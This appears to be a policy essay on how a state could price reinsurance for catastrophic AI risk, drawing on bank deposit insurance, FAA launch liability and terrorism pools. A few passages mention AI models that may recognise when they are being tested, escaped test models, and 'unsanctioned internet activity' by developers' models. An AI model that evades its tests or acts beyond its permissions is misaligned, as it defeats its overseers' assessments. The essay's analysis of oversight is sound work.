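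Some of what the study treated as the insurers' probability estimate may have been risk load. But even if two-thirds of the premium was load, the implied estimate was one in 1,200, still far above the official one. The episode weakens the case for giving a government laboratory sole charge of the base rate. Trout's wider review finds that insurers have priced the catastrophes they knew about fairly well, including cyberattacks, but missed the possibility of an attack like 9/11 altogether.

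### What a clean test is worth

A discount for passing a test should depend on how often a dangerous model would also pass. Suppose an insurer starts with a 20% belief that a model is dangerous, and a safe model passes the test 95% of the time. The model passes. If dangerous models pass 30% of the time, the chance that this one is dangerous is

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 7%

If dangerous models pass 80% of the time, the same sum gives about 17%, hardly less than the insurer believed before.

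Suppose a dangerous model has an expected loss of $80 million a year and a safe one $5 million. If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the fair annual premium before the test is $20 million (20% of $80 million plus 80% of $5 million).

| | Dangerous models pass 30% of the time | Dangerous models pass 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the model is dangerous after a pass | 7% | 17% |
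| Pure premium after a pass | $10.5 million | $18.0 million |
| Chance the model is dangerous after a fail | 78% | 50% |
| Pure premium after a fail | $63.3 million | $42.5 million |

The same clean result earns a discount of nearly half in the first case and a tenth in the second. A failed test raises the premium sharply in both, so an insurer can use a failure on a mediocre test to set prices but should give only a small discount for a pass.

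The insurer therefore needs to know the test's miss rate, which a developer's list of passed tests doesn't show. An assessor could estimate it by training some models to misbehave in known ways and counting how many its own testers catch. The estimate would still be a guess about real models, particularly those that can recognise when they are being tested. A second test with the same blind spot would also add little, because a dangerous model could pass both for the same reason.

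### Test scores as actuarial data

Trout and colleagues have the most developed plan for using test results to set premiums. They want insurers to treat performance evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial data" in place of the claims records that insurers lack. Their formula multiplies the severity of a typical loss by its probability and by the amount of use. It then adjusts for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of many simultaneous claims, and divides by one minus the profit margin.

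A hypothetical customer-service agent holds a million conversations a year. Testers run 20,000 simulated conversations and find ten costly mistakes, or one in 2,000. The insurer can therefore expect 500 mistakes a year, which cost $100,000 at $200 each. It multiplies this by 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.5 because the customer is a bank, and 1.1 for the chance that many customers claim together, which gives $148,500. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $165,000.

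The approach makes sense for this kind of loss. The tests resemble the agent's real work and apply to the current version of the customer's own system. Testers who attack the agent can also find out how bad a failure might get, for example by identifying the most sensitive data it can leak. If the tests are unrepresentative, the insurer will learn this from its claims within a year and can correct the price.

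Over time, the authors would like to combine such results into a rating schedule, like the ones American property insurers use. One schedule scores a town's fire protection from 0 to 105.5 points, based on its fire brigade, water supply and emergency communications. Another uses more than 1,200 data points to rate how well a community enforces its building codes. Better scores lead to lower premiums. An AI version would score the quality of an agent's safeguards, its monitoring, its results under stress and the company's management.

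It's doubtful that the scheme extends to catastrophes. Trout and colleagues think much of it would, including the evaluations, with more emphasis on preventing losses because there are so few developers to insure. But they also write that insurers "will always struggle to control or price" criminal misuse, and that their uncertainty is greatest about the risk of simultaneous losses. A state would mainly be covering these two risks.

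Rare failures are also hard to rule out statistically. If testers see no failures in *n* runs, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Ten thousand conversations without a failure would therefore rule out a failure rate above three in 10,000, which is useful for a chatbot. But if a model performs a billion tasks a year and the state wants to know that it will cause a catastrophe less than once in 1,000 years, testers would need three trillion runs without a failure. All of those runs would have to resemble real-world use, including use by criminals.

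Buildings burn every year, so insurers can check whether towns with better fire ratings have smaller losses. Catastrophes would be too rare to check a catastrophe score this way. Nuclear insurers found a partial substitute in other measures of safety. Their pool inspects each site and sets an engineering rating factor, which is a relativity, and Trout reports that this factor agrees reasonably well with regulators' reports and the industry's private safety index. An AI assessor could similarly compare its grades with near misses, such as escaped test models and stolen credentials. If developers with good grades had just as many near misses as developers with bad grades, the grades would probably be useless for predicting catastrophes too.

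Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and cyber insurers take off up to 25% for excellent security. Adjustments of this size are small compared with a base rate for AI risk that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Paying experts for honest answers

Trout proposed in 2024 to get the probabilities from a survey scored by the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. The method is meant for questions whose true answer nobody can check, such as the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe.

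A government agency would begin by estimating the cost of various disasters and writing the questions. A typical question would be how likely a given disaster is within a set period, for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that each respondent then gives two answers, their own belief and a prediction of how everyone else will answer.

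The scoring rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives an example in which half the respondents choose an answer. That answer earns a high score if the average prediction was that 25% would choose it, and a low score if the average prediction was 75%. In Prelec's formula, this part of the score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share, which gives ln(0.50 ÷ 0.25) = 0.69 in the first case and ln(0.50 ÷ 0.75) = −0.41 in the second. Respondents also earn points for accurately predicting how others will answer.

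Respondents have the best chance of a high score if they answer honestly, because the score rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Someone who thinks the risk is one in 100 will take that belief as slight evidence that other informed people agree, and will therefore expect that answer to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. The agency would pay respondents according to their scores, combine their estimates with the cost of each disaster, and publish a scale of fees that would apply until the next survey, perhaps a year later.

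Developers could take part without revealing their secrets, which is attractive for a backstop. An engineer who knew of a serious weakness could raise the estimate without describing the weakness.

But developers pay the fee, so they have a reason to give low estimates. Trout suggests making the survey payments large enough to outweigh this, or leaving out a developer's own answers when the agency calculates that developer's fee. Under the second remedy, however, a company could exaggerate its rivals' risk. He would also make independent experts the great majority of respondents, fine colluders, reward whistleblowers, and forbid participants from running their own polls just before the survey. A company that knew the results of such a poll could predict the others' answers without revealing its own information.

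The method needs many respondents because it compares predictions with actual frequencies. It is unclear where to find that many people who understand frontier AI and have no stake in the industry. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* also points out that respondents can settle into stable patterns of dishonest answers that pay at least as well as honest ones. A handful of developers who deal with one another constantly might find such a pattern.

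Tests of the truth serum have given mixed results. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review of ways to make survey answers more truthful, describes one experiment in which it removed the bias for only one of the goods people were valuing. In another, it worked better than asking people to swear an oath. Both experiments were very different from asking about a disaster that has never happened.

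Honest answers can still be wrong. The two groups of experts who disagreed about hacking puzzles were presumably both sincere. The theory also assumes that each person's view is some guide to the views of others, which fits poorly when three engineers know about a flaw and 300 outside experts don't. The engineers' answer would be rare and would barely affect the average. The institutes could help by giving every respondent the same confidential summary of test results before the survey. But the questions would have to name individual developers, or the fee would still depend only on computing power.

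### Letting investors set the price

The probability estimate behind a catastrophe bond comes from investors, who lose money if it is too low. In the version AI Frontiers proposes, a developer sets up a separate company that sells the bond and keeps the investors' money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined AI disaster happens, some or all of the investors' money goes to pay for the damage.

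AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average, and would want another 8% to 12%, four to six times the expected loss, for taking such an unfamiliar risk. The coupon would be 10% to 14% of the sum at stake. If five companies each paid about $10 million a year, their $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. Insurers have suggested similar prices. Trout reports, from conversations with them, that they might cover frontier developers' catastrophic risks for 6–10% of the policy limit, up to a few hundred million dollars. Ordinary cyber cover costs 0.05–0.5% of the limit.

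A traded price would narrow the range of possible base rates, though it wouldn't give one directly. Suppose a bond sells with a 12% coupon. If investors want a reward of twice the expected loss, on top of covering the loss itself, they must expect to lose 4% a year. If they want six times, they must expect to lose about 1.7%. That range is much narrower than the tenfold gap between the two panels in the ransomware study.

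The price of a $500 million bond would be for the wrong layer of risk, however, because losses would probably exhaust the bond long before they reached a state layer that starts at $13.5 billion, as in the nuclear example. The state could get a more relevant price by selling investors a small slice of its own layer, say 1% of losses between $13.5 billion and $33.5 billion. That bond would raise $200 million, and its price would reflect the risk that taxpayers carry.

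Investors would still need a basis for pricing the bonds. Trout and colleagues accept that a bond market might bring together scattered private information, but they point out that developers know far more than investors, and that someone must pay for an assessment before a bond can be sold. AI Frontiers proposes a similar assessment, in which each developer's coupon would vary with a safety index, and lists UK AISI among the organisations whose methods could be used in one. If a coupon were based partly on UK AISI's scores, it could not serve as an independent check on them.

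AI Frontiers also argues that if a bond failed to sell, that would suggest the risk was higher than officials had assumed. But investors could also stay away because they couldn't understand the contract, or because an AI disaster would cut the value of their technology shares on the same day. The definition of a disaster matters too. A bond that pays only after a court ruling could take years to settle, while one that pays on a measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to resources beyond a set limit, might pay when nobody had been harmed. In either case, the price would partly reflect the chance of a dispute over the wording.

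### Grades and pass marks

An assessor could avoid much of this false precision by sorting developers into a few grades, much as deposit insurers do with banks. Grades suit the evidence because tests detect large differences far more easily than small ones. With about 50 attempts on each of two models, testers would usually notice if one model's safeguards failed 20% of the time and the other's 2%. They would need more than 1,100 attempts on each to tell 4% from 2% as reliably. Testers could run that many attempts with automated prompts, but not with experts who spend hours on each one.

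Suppose the state wants to collect $120 million a year from six developers. It puts two in a low-risk grade with a relativity of 0.5, two in a standard grade, and two in a high-risk grade with a relativity of 2.

| Grade | Relativity | Premium for each developer | Fair premium if the base rate is ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.5 | $8.6 million | $86 million |
| Standard | 1 | $17.1 million | $171 million |
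| High risk | 2 | $34.3 million | $343 million |

If the base rate is ten times too low, the relativities are still correct, but taxpayers bear more than $1 billion a year of expected loss. Developers also have too little incentive to reduce risk. A high-risk developer saves about $17 million a year by improving to the standard grade, while the public gains about $171 million a year. If the improvement would cost $50 million a year, the developer won't make it. Correct relativities therefore aren't enough to make developers take proper care, which seriously weakens the case for using tests to set premiums.

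A condition of cover doesn't have this weakness, because the developer must meet it whatever the premium is. Trout notes that when cyber insurers can't price a company's security precisely, they base the premium on crude facts such as the company's size and industry, and refuse cover unless it uses basic protections such as a second login step. He thinks crude prices would at least discourage developers from deploying too much too fast, even if they did little to make each deployment safer.

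A pass mark gives developers no reason to do better than the minimum, and it gives a developer just below the line a strong reason to dispute the test. At the 95% pass rate for safe models used earlier, an assessor that ran 24 rounds of tests a year would wrongly fail about one safe model every year, and where insurance is compulsory that model could not lawfully operate. Raising the pass rate for safe models would usually let more of the dangerous models pass too.

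The assessor could refuse a developer only for gross failures that are clear without precise measurement, such as weights that a hired team can steal in a week or safeguards that any customer can switch off. It could grade all other developers, and any that disputed their grade could pay for a retest. The treasury would still have to choose the base rate, preferably with advice from underwriters who would lose money if it was too low.

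## Have public agencies set insurance terms from technical assessments before?

American regulators have used confidential grades to price insurance for banks since 1993. Another federal agency has calculated since 1988 how much insurance each commercial rocket launch needs before the government becomes liable. An AI assessor would have much weaker evidence than either agency, but it would face many of the same choices. Terrorism risk is closer to AI risk because nobody can estimate well how often attacks will happen. The governments that back terrorism insurance ask much less of technical experts.

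### Bank examinations

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when an American bank fails, using a fund that the banks pay into. For nearly 60 years every bank paid the same rate. After the bank failures of the 1980s, Congress told the FDIC to base each bank's rate on its risk. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) describes how the agency did this.

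It already had a source of technical judgement in bank examinations. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of most banks every 12 or 18 months, and a bank can't refuse one. Examiners grade each bank from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS). They also give each bank an overall grade, which is a judgement and need not equal the average of the six.

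Some banks wanted the FDIC to ignore these grades and use only objective measures. The agency kept the grades because it judged that examiners, who are in regular contact with a bank, learn more about its risks than anyone can from its accounts. It also used capital levels, so that a weak bank that raised more capital would see its premium fall at once. It sorted banks into nine groups, based on three levels of capital and three levels of examiner concern.

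The prices barely reflected this work. The safest group paid 23 basis points (hundredths of 1%) of its deposits and the riskiest paid 31, so a bank with $1 billion of deposits paid between $2.3 million and $3.1 million. The FDIC knew that expected losses differed by more than that, but it kept the range narrow because the fund needed money, most banks were in the safest group, and a steep charge might have caused a weak bank to fail.

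Congress then made the problem worse by barring the FDIC from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks once the fund reached its target. More than 95% of insured institutions paid nothing for almost ten years, until Congress changed the law in 2006, though examiners kept grading banks throughout. An AI assessor could likewise do good work for a decade and have almost no effect on what developers paid.

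### From grade to rate

The FDIC now has one formula for small banks and another for large ones. LegalFix's *Assessment pricing methods* reproduces both as they stood in 2019. A large bank's total score is

*S* = (0.3 *C* + 0.5 *A* + 0.2 *F*) × *V*

where *C* comes from the CAMELS grades, *A* and *F* measure how well the bank could withstand losses on its assets and a loss of funding, and *V* reflects how much its failure would cost the fund. Higher scores mean more risk. *C* runs from 25 to 100 and *V* from 0.8 to 1.2. A bank with a total score of 30 pays the lowest rate, and one with a score of 90 pays the highest.

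A bank with *A* = 40, *F* = 30 and *V* = 1 scores 33.5, close to the minimum, if the examiners give it their best grades, and 56 if they give it their worst. The examiners' grades can raise the price considerably, but they can't take an otherwise sound bank anywhere near the top of the scale.

The FDIC can move the score by up to 15 points for risks that the formula misses. Before making an adjustment that raises the score, the agency must give the bank its reasons and a chance to respond, but the score can rise without notice if the bank's grades or financial measures get worse. A bank that disagrees with its risk assignment can ask the FDIC for a review within 90 days. It must challenge a CAMELS grade separately, with the regulator that gave the grade, which may be the FDIC or another agency.

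For small banks, the formula combines seven financial ratios with a weighted average of the six grades, in which capital and management count for 25% each. It also predicts a different outcome from the older method, which based the FDIC's price partly on the grades its examiners were likely to give next. According to FDIC (2016), the older method used a statistical model to estimate the chance that a well-rated bank's overall grade would fall to 3 or worse within a year, as a stand-in for its chance of failing.

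The FDIC replaced that model in 2016 with one that estimates the chance of failure over three years. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Issues Final Rule on Small Bank Deposit Insurance* (2016) reports that the agency also dropped the old risk categories, so a bank whose grade slips now pays somewhat more rather than a much higher rate. The FDIC could make these changes because it had dealt with hundreds of failed banks in two financial crises. An AI scheme would have to start with something like the older method. Its administrators could learn to predict which developers would do badly in next year's tests, but they would have no past disasters to use in checking whether the tests mattered.

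### Do the rates track risk?

Deposit insurance premiums track bank risk better than they used to. Established community banks pay between 5 and 32 basis points, according to the Kansas City Fed, so the riskiest pay more than six times the lowest rate. In 1993, the riskiest banks paid about a third more than the lowest rate.

The grades become less accurate as they age. Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther found in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (1995) that once an examination was more than about two quarters old, a statistical model using current accounts usually predicted bank failure better than the grade did. AI models change faster than banks, so an institute's grade would probably become outdated sooner.

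Sometimes everyone misses a coming failure. Examiners rated Silicon Valley Bank satisfactory overall until August 2022, seven months before it collapsed. The government then protected even the deposits above the insurance limit, and the FDIC has recovered the cost through a special charge on other banks. The FDIC (2025) reduced the eighth quarterly instalment from 3.36 to 2.97 basis points to avoid collecting too much. The mistake was easy to pay for because many healthy banks shared the cost.

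Banks still argue about how much judgement should go into their supervisory ratings. In May 2026 US regulators proposed changes to the CAMELS rating system that would be its first major revision since 1996 (Morgan Lewis, *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated*, 2026). Lenders were expected to welcome the proposal after years of complaints (Bloomberg Law, *US Regulators Propose Reshaping Secret Bank Ratings Process*, 2026). Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, objects that it would reduce scrutiny of management and leave regulators blind to signs of future trouble.

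AI developers would probably make the same complaint as the banks. An assessor can record whether a model broke into a test network, but must judge whether a company's leaders take safety seriously, and a company whose payments depend on that judgment will contest it. If Rossi is right about banks, though, that judgment may be among the most useful things an assessor can provide.

### The maximum probable loss of a rocket launch

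A company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch a commercial rocket from the United States, and must give the agency the information required to assess the flight. The FAA calculates a "maximum probable loss" for each licence, and the company must insure itself up to that amount.

The FAA's rules define the term by probability. For injury and damage to outsiders, a loss counts if it has at least a one in ten million chance of happening. For government property the threshold is one in 100,000. If *P*(*x*) is the chance that a launch does at least *x* dollars of damage to outsiders, the maximum probable loss is the largest *x* for which *P*(*x*) is still one in ten million or more. For an invented launch, the figures might look like this:

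| Damage to outsiders | Chance that the launch does at least this much |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| $80 million | 1 in 1 million |
| $200 million | 1 in 10 million |
| $900 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The maximum probable loss is $200 million, so the company buys $200 million of insurance. The law never requires more than $500 million for outsiders' claims. The federal government is potentially liable for losses above the insurance, up to a limit that Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimated at $3.1 billion in 2017, but Congress would have to approve the money first. The company is liable for anything beyond that limit, as SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Wants FAA To Update Method for Calculating Liability Insurance Requirements* explains.

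The government charges nothing for its layer, which looks reasonable because its expected payout is so small that billing for it would cost a fair part of the amount collected. In the example, the government would pay for damage between $200 million and $900 million at most once in ten million launches, so that $700 million of coverage costs it at most $70 a launch on average. The remaining $2.4 billion of its layer adds about $2.40 a launch.

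All of this depends on a physical model. Engineers know a rocket's route, how much fuel it carries and roughly how it would break up, so they can estimate where the debris would fall at each moment of the flight and how many people live underneath. The FAA then assigns a dollar amount to each casualty.

### What the auditors found

According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Commercial Space Launch Indemnification Outdated* (2012), GAO found that year that the FAA had used the same method since 1988 without updating crucial parts of it, including the cost of a casualty, and that no outside experts had reviewed it. Insurance officials and risk modellers called the method outdated.

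The FAA valued each casualty at $3 million. Consumer prices roughly doubled between 1988 and 2017, so by then the same harm would have cost about $6 million even if courts had not become more generous. A launch operator that needed $400 million of insurance would have bought only about $200 million, and the taxpayer's layer would have started at about half the level it should have.

GAO recommended that the FAA review its method periodically and update it where appropriate. Three years later Congress passed a law that ordered an evaluation and required the FAA to protect the government from greater costs without making launch companies buy more insurance than necessary. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) found that the FAA's evaluation did not fully meet the requirements. In a report to Congress, FAA (2021) accepts that the accuracy of its calculation directly affects the chance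 that the government will have to pay.

Outside auditors had to find these faults because no accident had exposed them. As of 2012, nobody had ever made a claim under the government's promise, so the FAA could have been wrong by a factor of 100 without any claim revealing it. The same problem applies to AI, because a backstop that never pays out gives its assessor no feedback, and a number entered at the start can go uncorrected for decades.

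The FAA decides how much insurance a company needs, and insurers set the price. Federal law gives the company some protection against a bad calculation. It requires the agency to amend its figure when new information warrants it, and it provides for hearings on the terms of a licence.

### Terrorism cover without technical grades

The American terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created after the attacks of September 2001, operates without assessing how risky each customer is. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how the programme shares losses. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to business customers. After a large attack, each insurer pays a deductible, set as a percentage of its premiums, and the government pays most of the rest. The Treasury charges no premium in advance. If total insured losses stay below thresholds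 set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial insurance.

After an attack, the Treasury secretary must make the hard decision of whether to certify it as terrorism, and no federal money can flow without that certification. The secretary consults the attorney general and the homeland security secretary, and the law bars courts from reviewing the decision. In the programme's first two decades no secretary certified any attack, including the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. Insurers can estimate their own share of the losses from a given attack, but they can't know in advance whether a politician will call it terrorism.

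Britain's Pool Re charges premiums. The insurance industry set it up in 1993, after bombings in the City of London, because reinsurers had decided that terrorism was too expensive and too difficult to model. HM Treasury agreed to stand behind it as reinsurer of last resort. In a presentation to the US Treasury, Pool Re's staff said the scheme had more than £10 billion in funds and reinsurance to use before taxpayers paid.

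Pool Re gets its technical advice mostly from universities and private firms. Pool Re (2022) names Cranfield University, the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter as partners in its modelling. Cranfield supplied an explosion simulation tool and its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and worked with the modelling company Decision Lab and the intelligence company IMSL. Cranfield also had staff with security clearance, which an adviser on AI weapons risks would need too.

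These models estimate the damage from attacks better than their frequency. A blast model can use a truck bomb's size and the surrounding buildings to estimate the damage to a particular street, but it can't estimate how likely the attack is. Pool Re describes the long absence of a mainstream model, especially of how often attacks happen, as a major barrier for private insurers. It has still charged premiums for over 30 years, and these have built up a fund that is useful even if nobody can show that any one premium was correct.

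Pool Re has also moved towards assessing each insurer's whole portfolio instead of individual buildings. HM Treasury describes reforms, due to start in 2025, that would replace Pool Re's underwriting manual with one price for each member's portfolio, based on detailed location data. Members would then be free to set their own prices for customers' terrorism cover, according to a Pool Re consultation document (2022).

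Certification also works differently in Britain, where the government certifies an act of terrorism but a tribunal can settle a dispute with a ruling that binds both sides. Pool Re (2024) points out that its cover fits back to back with ordinary property insurance, so a building's owner is paid whether or not the government certifies an attack. If it does, the scheme pays. Otherwise, the exclusion in the property policy never takes effect, and the property insurer pays.

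### Asking insurers to price imaginary AI disasters

Carpenter and his co-authors want to adapt for AI the yearly exercise in which the Treasury asks insurers to estimate the losses from an imagined terrorist attack. All but the smallest insurers have been required to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond. An outside firm collects the answers and passes them to the Treasury in anonymous, combined form.

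In the scenario for the 2026 exercise, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over several data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. The Treasury gives insurers the crash coordinates and the kinds of buildings affected, and tells them to assume that the cloud service returns within a week. Insurers work out the property damage, lost business and disability claims, then divide the total between themselves and the government.

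An AI version would replace the terrorists with, for example, a model that disables hospital systems in 30 states. The proposal has several advantages. The terrorism programme costs the government $4–7 million a year to run, far less than the $45 million estimated earlier for a full technical assessor. It also reaches far more of the market than private exercises do. According to Carpenter and colleagues, more than 700 insurers may have taken part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's of London. The scenarios might also prompt precautions, even if the loss estimates turn out to be of little use.

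They consider the objection that AI disasters could be much larger than terrorist attacks and could trigger one another, so the exercise would have to grow until it hardly resembled the original. They reply that much of the damage would be of kinds insurers already understand, and that nobody can know whether the method can be extended this far until someone tries it. That seems right given what the exercise would cost.

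Their claim that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible disasters is weaker. The exercise takes the disaster as given, so an insurer can put a careful figure on an absurd scenario. The institutes might help by ruling out scenarios that depend on abilities no model has yet shown.

Insurers' answers are also an incomplete measure of the danger, because insurers count only the losses that their policies cover. If more of them exclude AI from ordinary policies, their estimates for the same disaster will fall from one year to the next, even though the damage is the same and victims bear more of it. A government using the exercise to size a backstop would need to ask for the uninsured losses too.

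### What carries over to AI

| | Was access compulsory? | Loss data or a physical model? | Did the technical body set the price? | Could the insured appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance | Yes | Hundreds of bank failures | Partly; the FDIC sets rates, using grades from its own and other agencies' examiners | Yes, against the rate and the grade separately |
| Rocket launches | Yes, to get a licence | A physical model, but no claims on the government by 2012 | No; the FAA sets the amount of insurance and insurers set the price | Federal law provides for hearings on licence terms |
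| US terrorism programme | Insurers must supply loss estimates | Imagined scenarios | No advance price | Not in court, if the dispute is over certification |
| Pool Re | Members have to report what they insure | Damage models, with little on frequency | No; outside experts advise and Pool Re sets the price | Yes, a tribunal can settle certification |

In the two schemes where an agency assesses each customer, the assessment is mandatory. None of the four schemes offers support for basing a developer's terms on tests that the developer can decline, as the institutes' current agreements allow.

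The procedures for banks would transfer fairly easily. An AI scheme could publish its formula, limit how much the assessor's judgement can change the price, and let a bad result take effect immediately while the developer prepares its reply. It could also send disputes about tests to engineers and disputes about bills to actuaries. The scheme would need to consider secrecy, too. The FDIC restricts disclosure of a bank's risk classification because it could reveal something about the bank's confidential grade. A developer's premium could reveal something about its assessment in the same way, and with only six developers, premiums would be easy to compare.

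The statistical approach used for banks would not work for AI developers, because catastrophes would be too rare to fit a formula to. If one bank in 200 fails each year, 8,500 banks produce more than 40 failures a year, enough to find out fairly quickly whether badly graded banks fail more often. If each of six AI developers has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the first will arrive after about 167 years on average.

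A small industry also cannot pay for mistakes afterwards as banks do. If one of six developers caused a disaster that cost the state $26.5 billion, as in the nuclear-style example, the other five would each owe $5.3 billion for a competitor's actions. A surcharge on the thousands of businesses that use AI would be easier to collect, but it would do little to make developers careful.

The launch method is attractive because it uses a stated probability to set where the public layer begins. But AI has no equivalent of the debris model, and the launch threshold would be unworkable. In the nuclear-style example, the $40 billion accident has a one in 1,000 chance each year. If developers had to insure every loss with at least a one in ten million chance, they would need all $40 billion of cover and probably a great deal more, which no private market could sell them. The state's layer for AI would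 have to begin where private insurance capacity ends, and a disaster would be far more likely to reach it than in the launch scheme. That layer could easily cost tens of millions of dollars a year in expected losses, so the case for providing cover free, which is reasonable for rockets, fails for AI.

Whoever writes the rules could avoid the FAA's mistake by giving every number in them an expiry date and paying outsiders to check the method before each renewal. Renewal every few months would be sensible for any number that depends on what AI models can do. A yearly adjustment for inflation would have been enough for the sum the FAA assigned to each casualty.

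Pool Re's back-to-back cover may be the most useful feature to copy, and it requires no AI expertise. If ordinary policies excluded only those AI losses that the state had certified and agreed to pay, a hospital could be paid for its ruined computers without having to prove which model had failed or why. This could prevent disputes like the one between Merck and its insurers over NotPetya.

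## Could the institutes judge the developers they work with impartially?

The FAA office that calculates how much insurance a launch needs also has a legal duty to promote commercial spaceflight. An AI institute that became a technical assessor would have a similar conflict. UK AISI and CAISI both help developers find and repair faults in their models, and as assessors they would also have to tell the government which developers are dangerous enough to pay more for reinsurance. Developers could sway an institute's judgement because they work closely with it, and ministers could because they control its budget and choose its director.

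### Partners in finding faults

CAISI's mandate is friendly to industry. The centre is companies' main contact in government for testing and "collaborative research". According to NIST, it must also help them develop voluntary standards and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An official who tells those governments that American models need less regulation would find it awkward to report that one of the models could cause a catastrophe.

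The institutes work even more closely with developers day to day. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that, under the August 2024 agreements, the American institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on safety improvements. OpenAI describes joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse, followed by rapid exchanges to fix the flaws. CyberScoop reports that the company said its work with NIST gave it insights into two new vulnerabilities. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, this kind of work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help leading developers strengthen their systems.

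A backstop would want the institutes to keep helping developers, because that help gets flaws fixed. But a tester who spends three weeks helping a developer rebuild a safeguard, and then has to score it, is partly grading her own work. Largely for this reason, American law has since 2002 barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

Many of the testers also used to work at the companies. CAISI's head of AI safety used to work at OpenAI, and so did UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung. This is mostly an advantage, since former employees know where to look for weaknesses. American law already bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own investments, which should prevent conflicts over any shares they have kept. It is harder to keep testers from being influenced by the hope of a future job with a developer.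 A two-year ban on joining a company the tester had graded would help, but because there are only about six developers, it would cover most of the good jobs in the field, and some people would refuse to join the institute.

UK AISI has published its successful attacks on developers' safeguards and the unsanctioned internet activity of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which is good evidence that it is willing to embarrass its partners. But those findings didn't affect what any developer had to pay, and companies might push back harder on findings that did.

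### Money from the industry

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing to British AI security research, at $50 million a year for five years. According to Insurance Journal's *Nvidia Pledges $250 Million to UK AI Safety Research* (2026), the computing is meant for testing the safety of AI agents and will connect work at Oxford, Imperial College and University College London. The article doesn't name UK AISI as a recipient, so the pledge isn't evidence that Nvidia funds the institute.

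If UK AISI did receive a large share, it would have reason to worry about losing it. The yearly value of the pledge is more than 60% of the institute's budget. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that UK AISI tests, so a finding that delayed their next models could reduce Nvidia's sales. The pledge also depends on Nvidia's management. Eastland (2026) reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that by mid-November Nvidia had ousted Jensen Huang, the chief executive who announced the pledge. His successor may well honour the pledge, but an assessor needs to know that it can still run its tests in year four.

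In the United States, the EPIC Act, which may not pass, would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies and philanthropies could support parts of NIST, including CAISI. The Institute for Progress favours the idea and expects it to suit fellowships and large partnerships with industry, while Congress would still have to fund the core work. However, a fellow whose salary came from a developer's donation could end up testing that developer's model. The foundation could avoid this by pooling donations and giving donors no say in who gets the money, but CAISI would still know who its main donors were.

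A compulsory fee would be safer than a gift, because a developer could stop giving after a bad result but couldn't refuse a fee required by law. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and banks must pay for deposit insurance even if they dislike their supervisory ratings. Drug companies do have some influence over their fees, because the FDA negotiates with them every five years before Congress renews the law.

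How inspectors are chosen and paid can greatly affect how truthfully they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment with several hundred factories, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues gave about half of them randomly assigned auditors, paid those auditors from a common fund, and sometimes checked their work with a second measurement. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself, but an assessor of AI developers could adopt all of the changes fairly easily.

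### Would prices make developers less candid?

The most serious objection to using the institutes as assessors is that developers might tell them less. A developer that discovers a flaw can now ask UK AISI for help at no cost. If UK AISI also advised on premiums, the same request could raise what the developer pays.

Suppose the flaw adds $20 million a year to the state's expected loss, and the developer finds it just after its policy begins. If the higher price lasts for the rest of the year, reporting the flaw costs the developer $20 million. If the developer says nothing, the assessor has perhaps a 30% chance of discovering the flaw anyway. Silence is therefore cheaper unless discovery would cost the developer more than about $67 million (20 ÷ 0.3).

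The result changes if the higher price applies only until the developer repairs the flaw. If the repair takes a month, reporting costs about $1.7 million and is worthwhile if discovery would cost more than about $5.6 million. The example leaves out the value of the institute's help and the developer's wish to avoid a disaster, both of which favour reporting. It also leaves out the harm to informal communication, which is hard to price. Engineers can now send testers a half-formed worry, but if premiums depended on such messages, the company's lawyers would want to read them first.

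American officials have recently accepted a version of this argument. Eastland reports that on 12 November the president's AI task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months, because the threat of enforcement might discourage companies from reporting cyber incidents. A month earlier, the task force had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report and fix such incidents. The reversal shows that officials take the problem seriously, but it isn't evidence of how developers behave.

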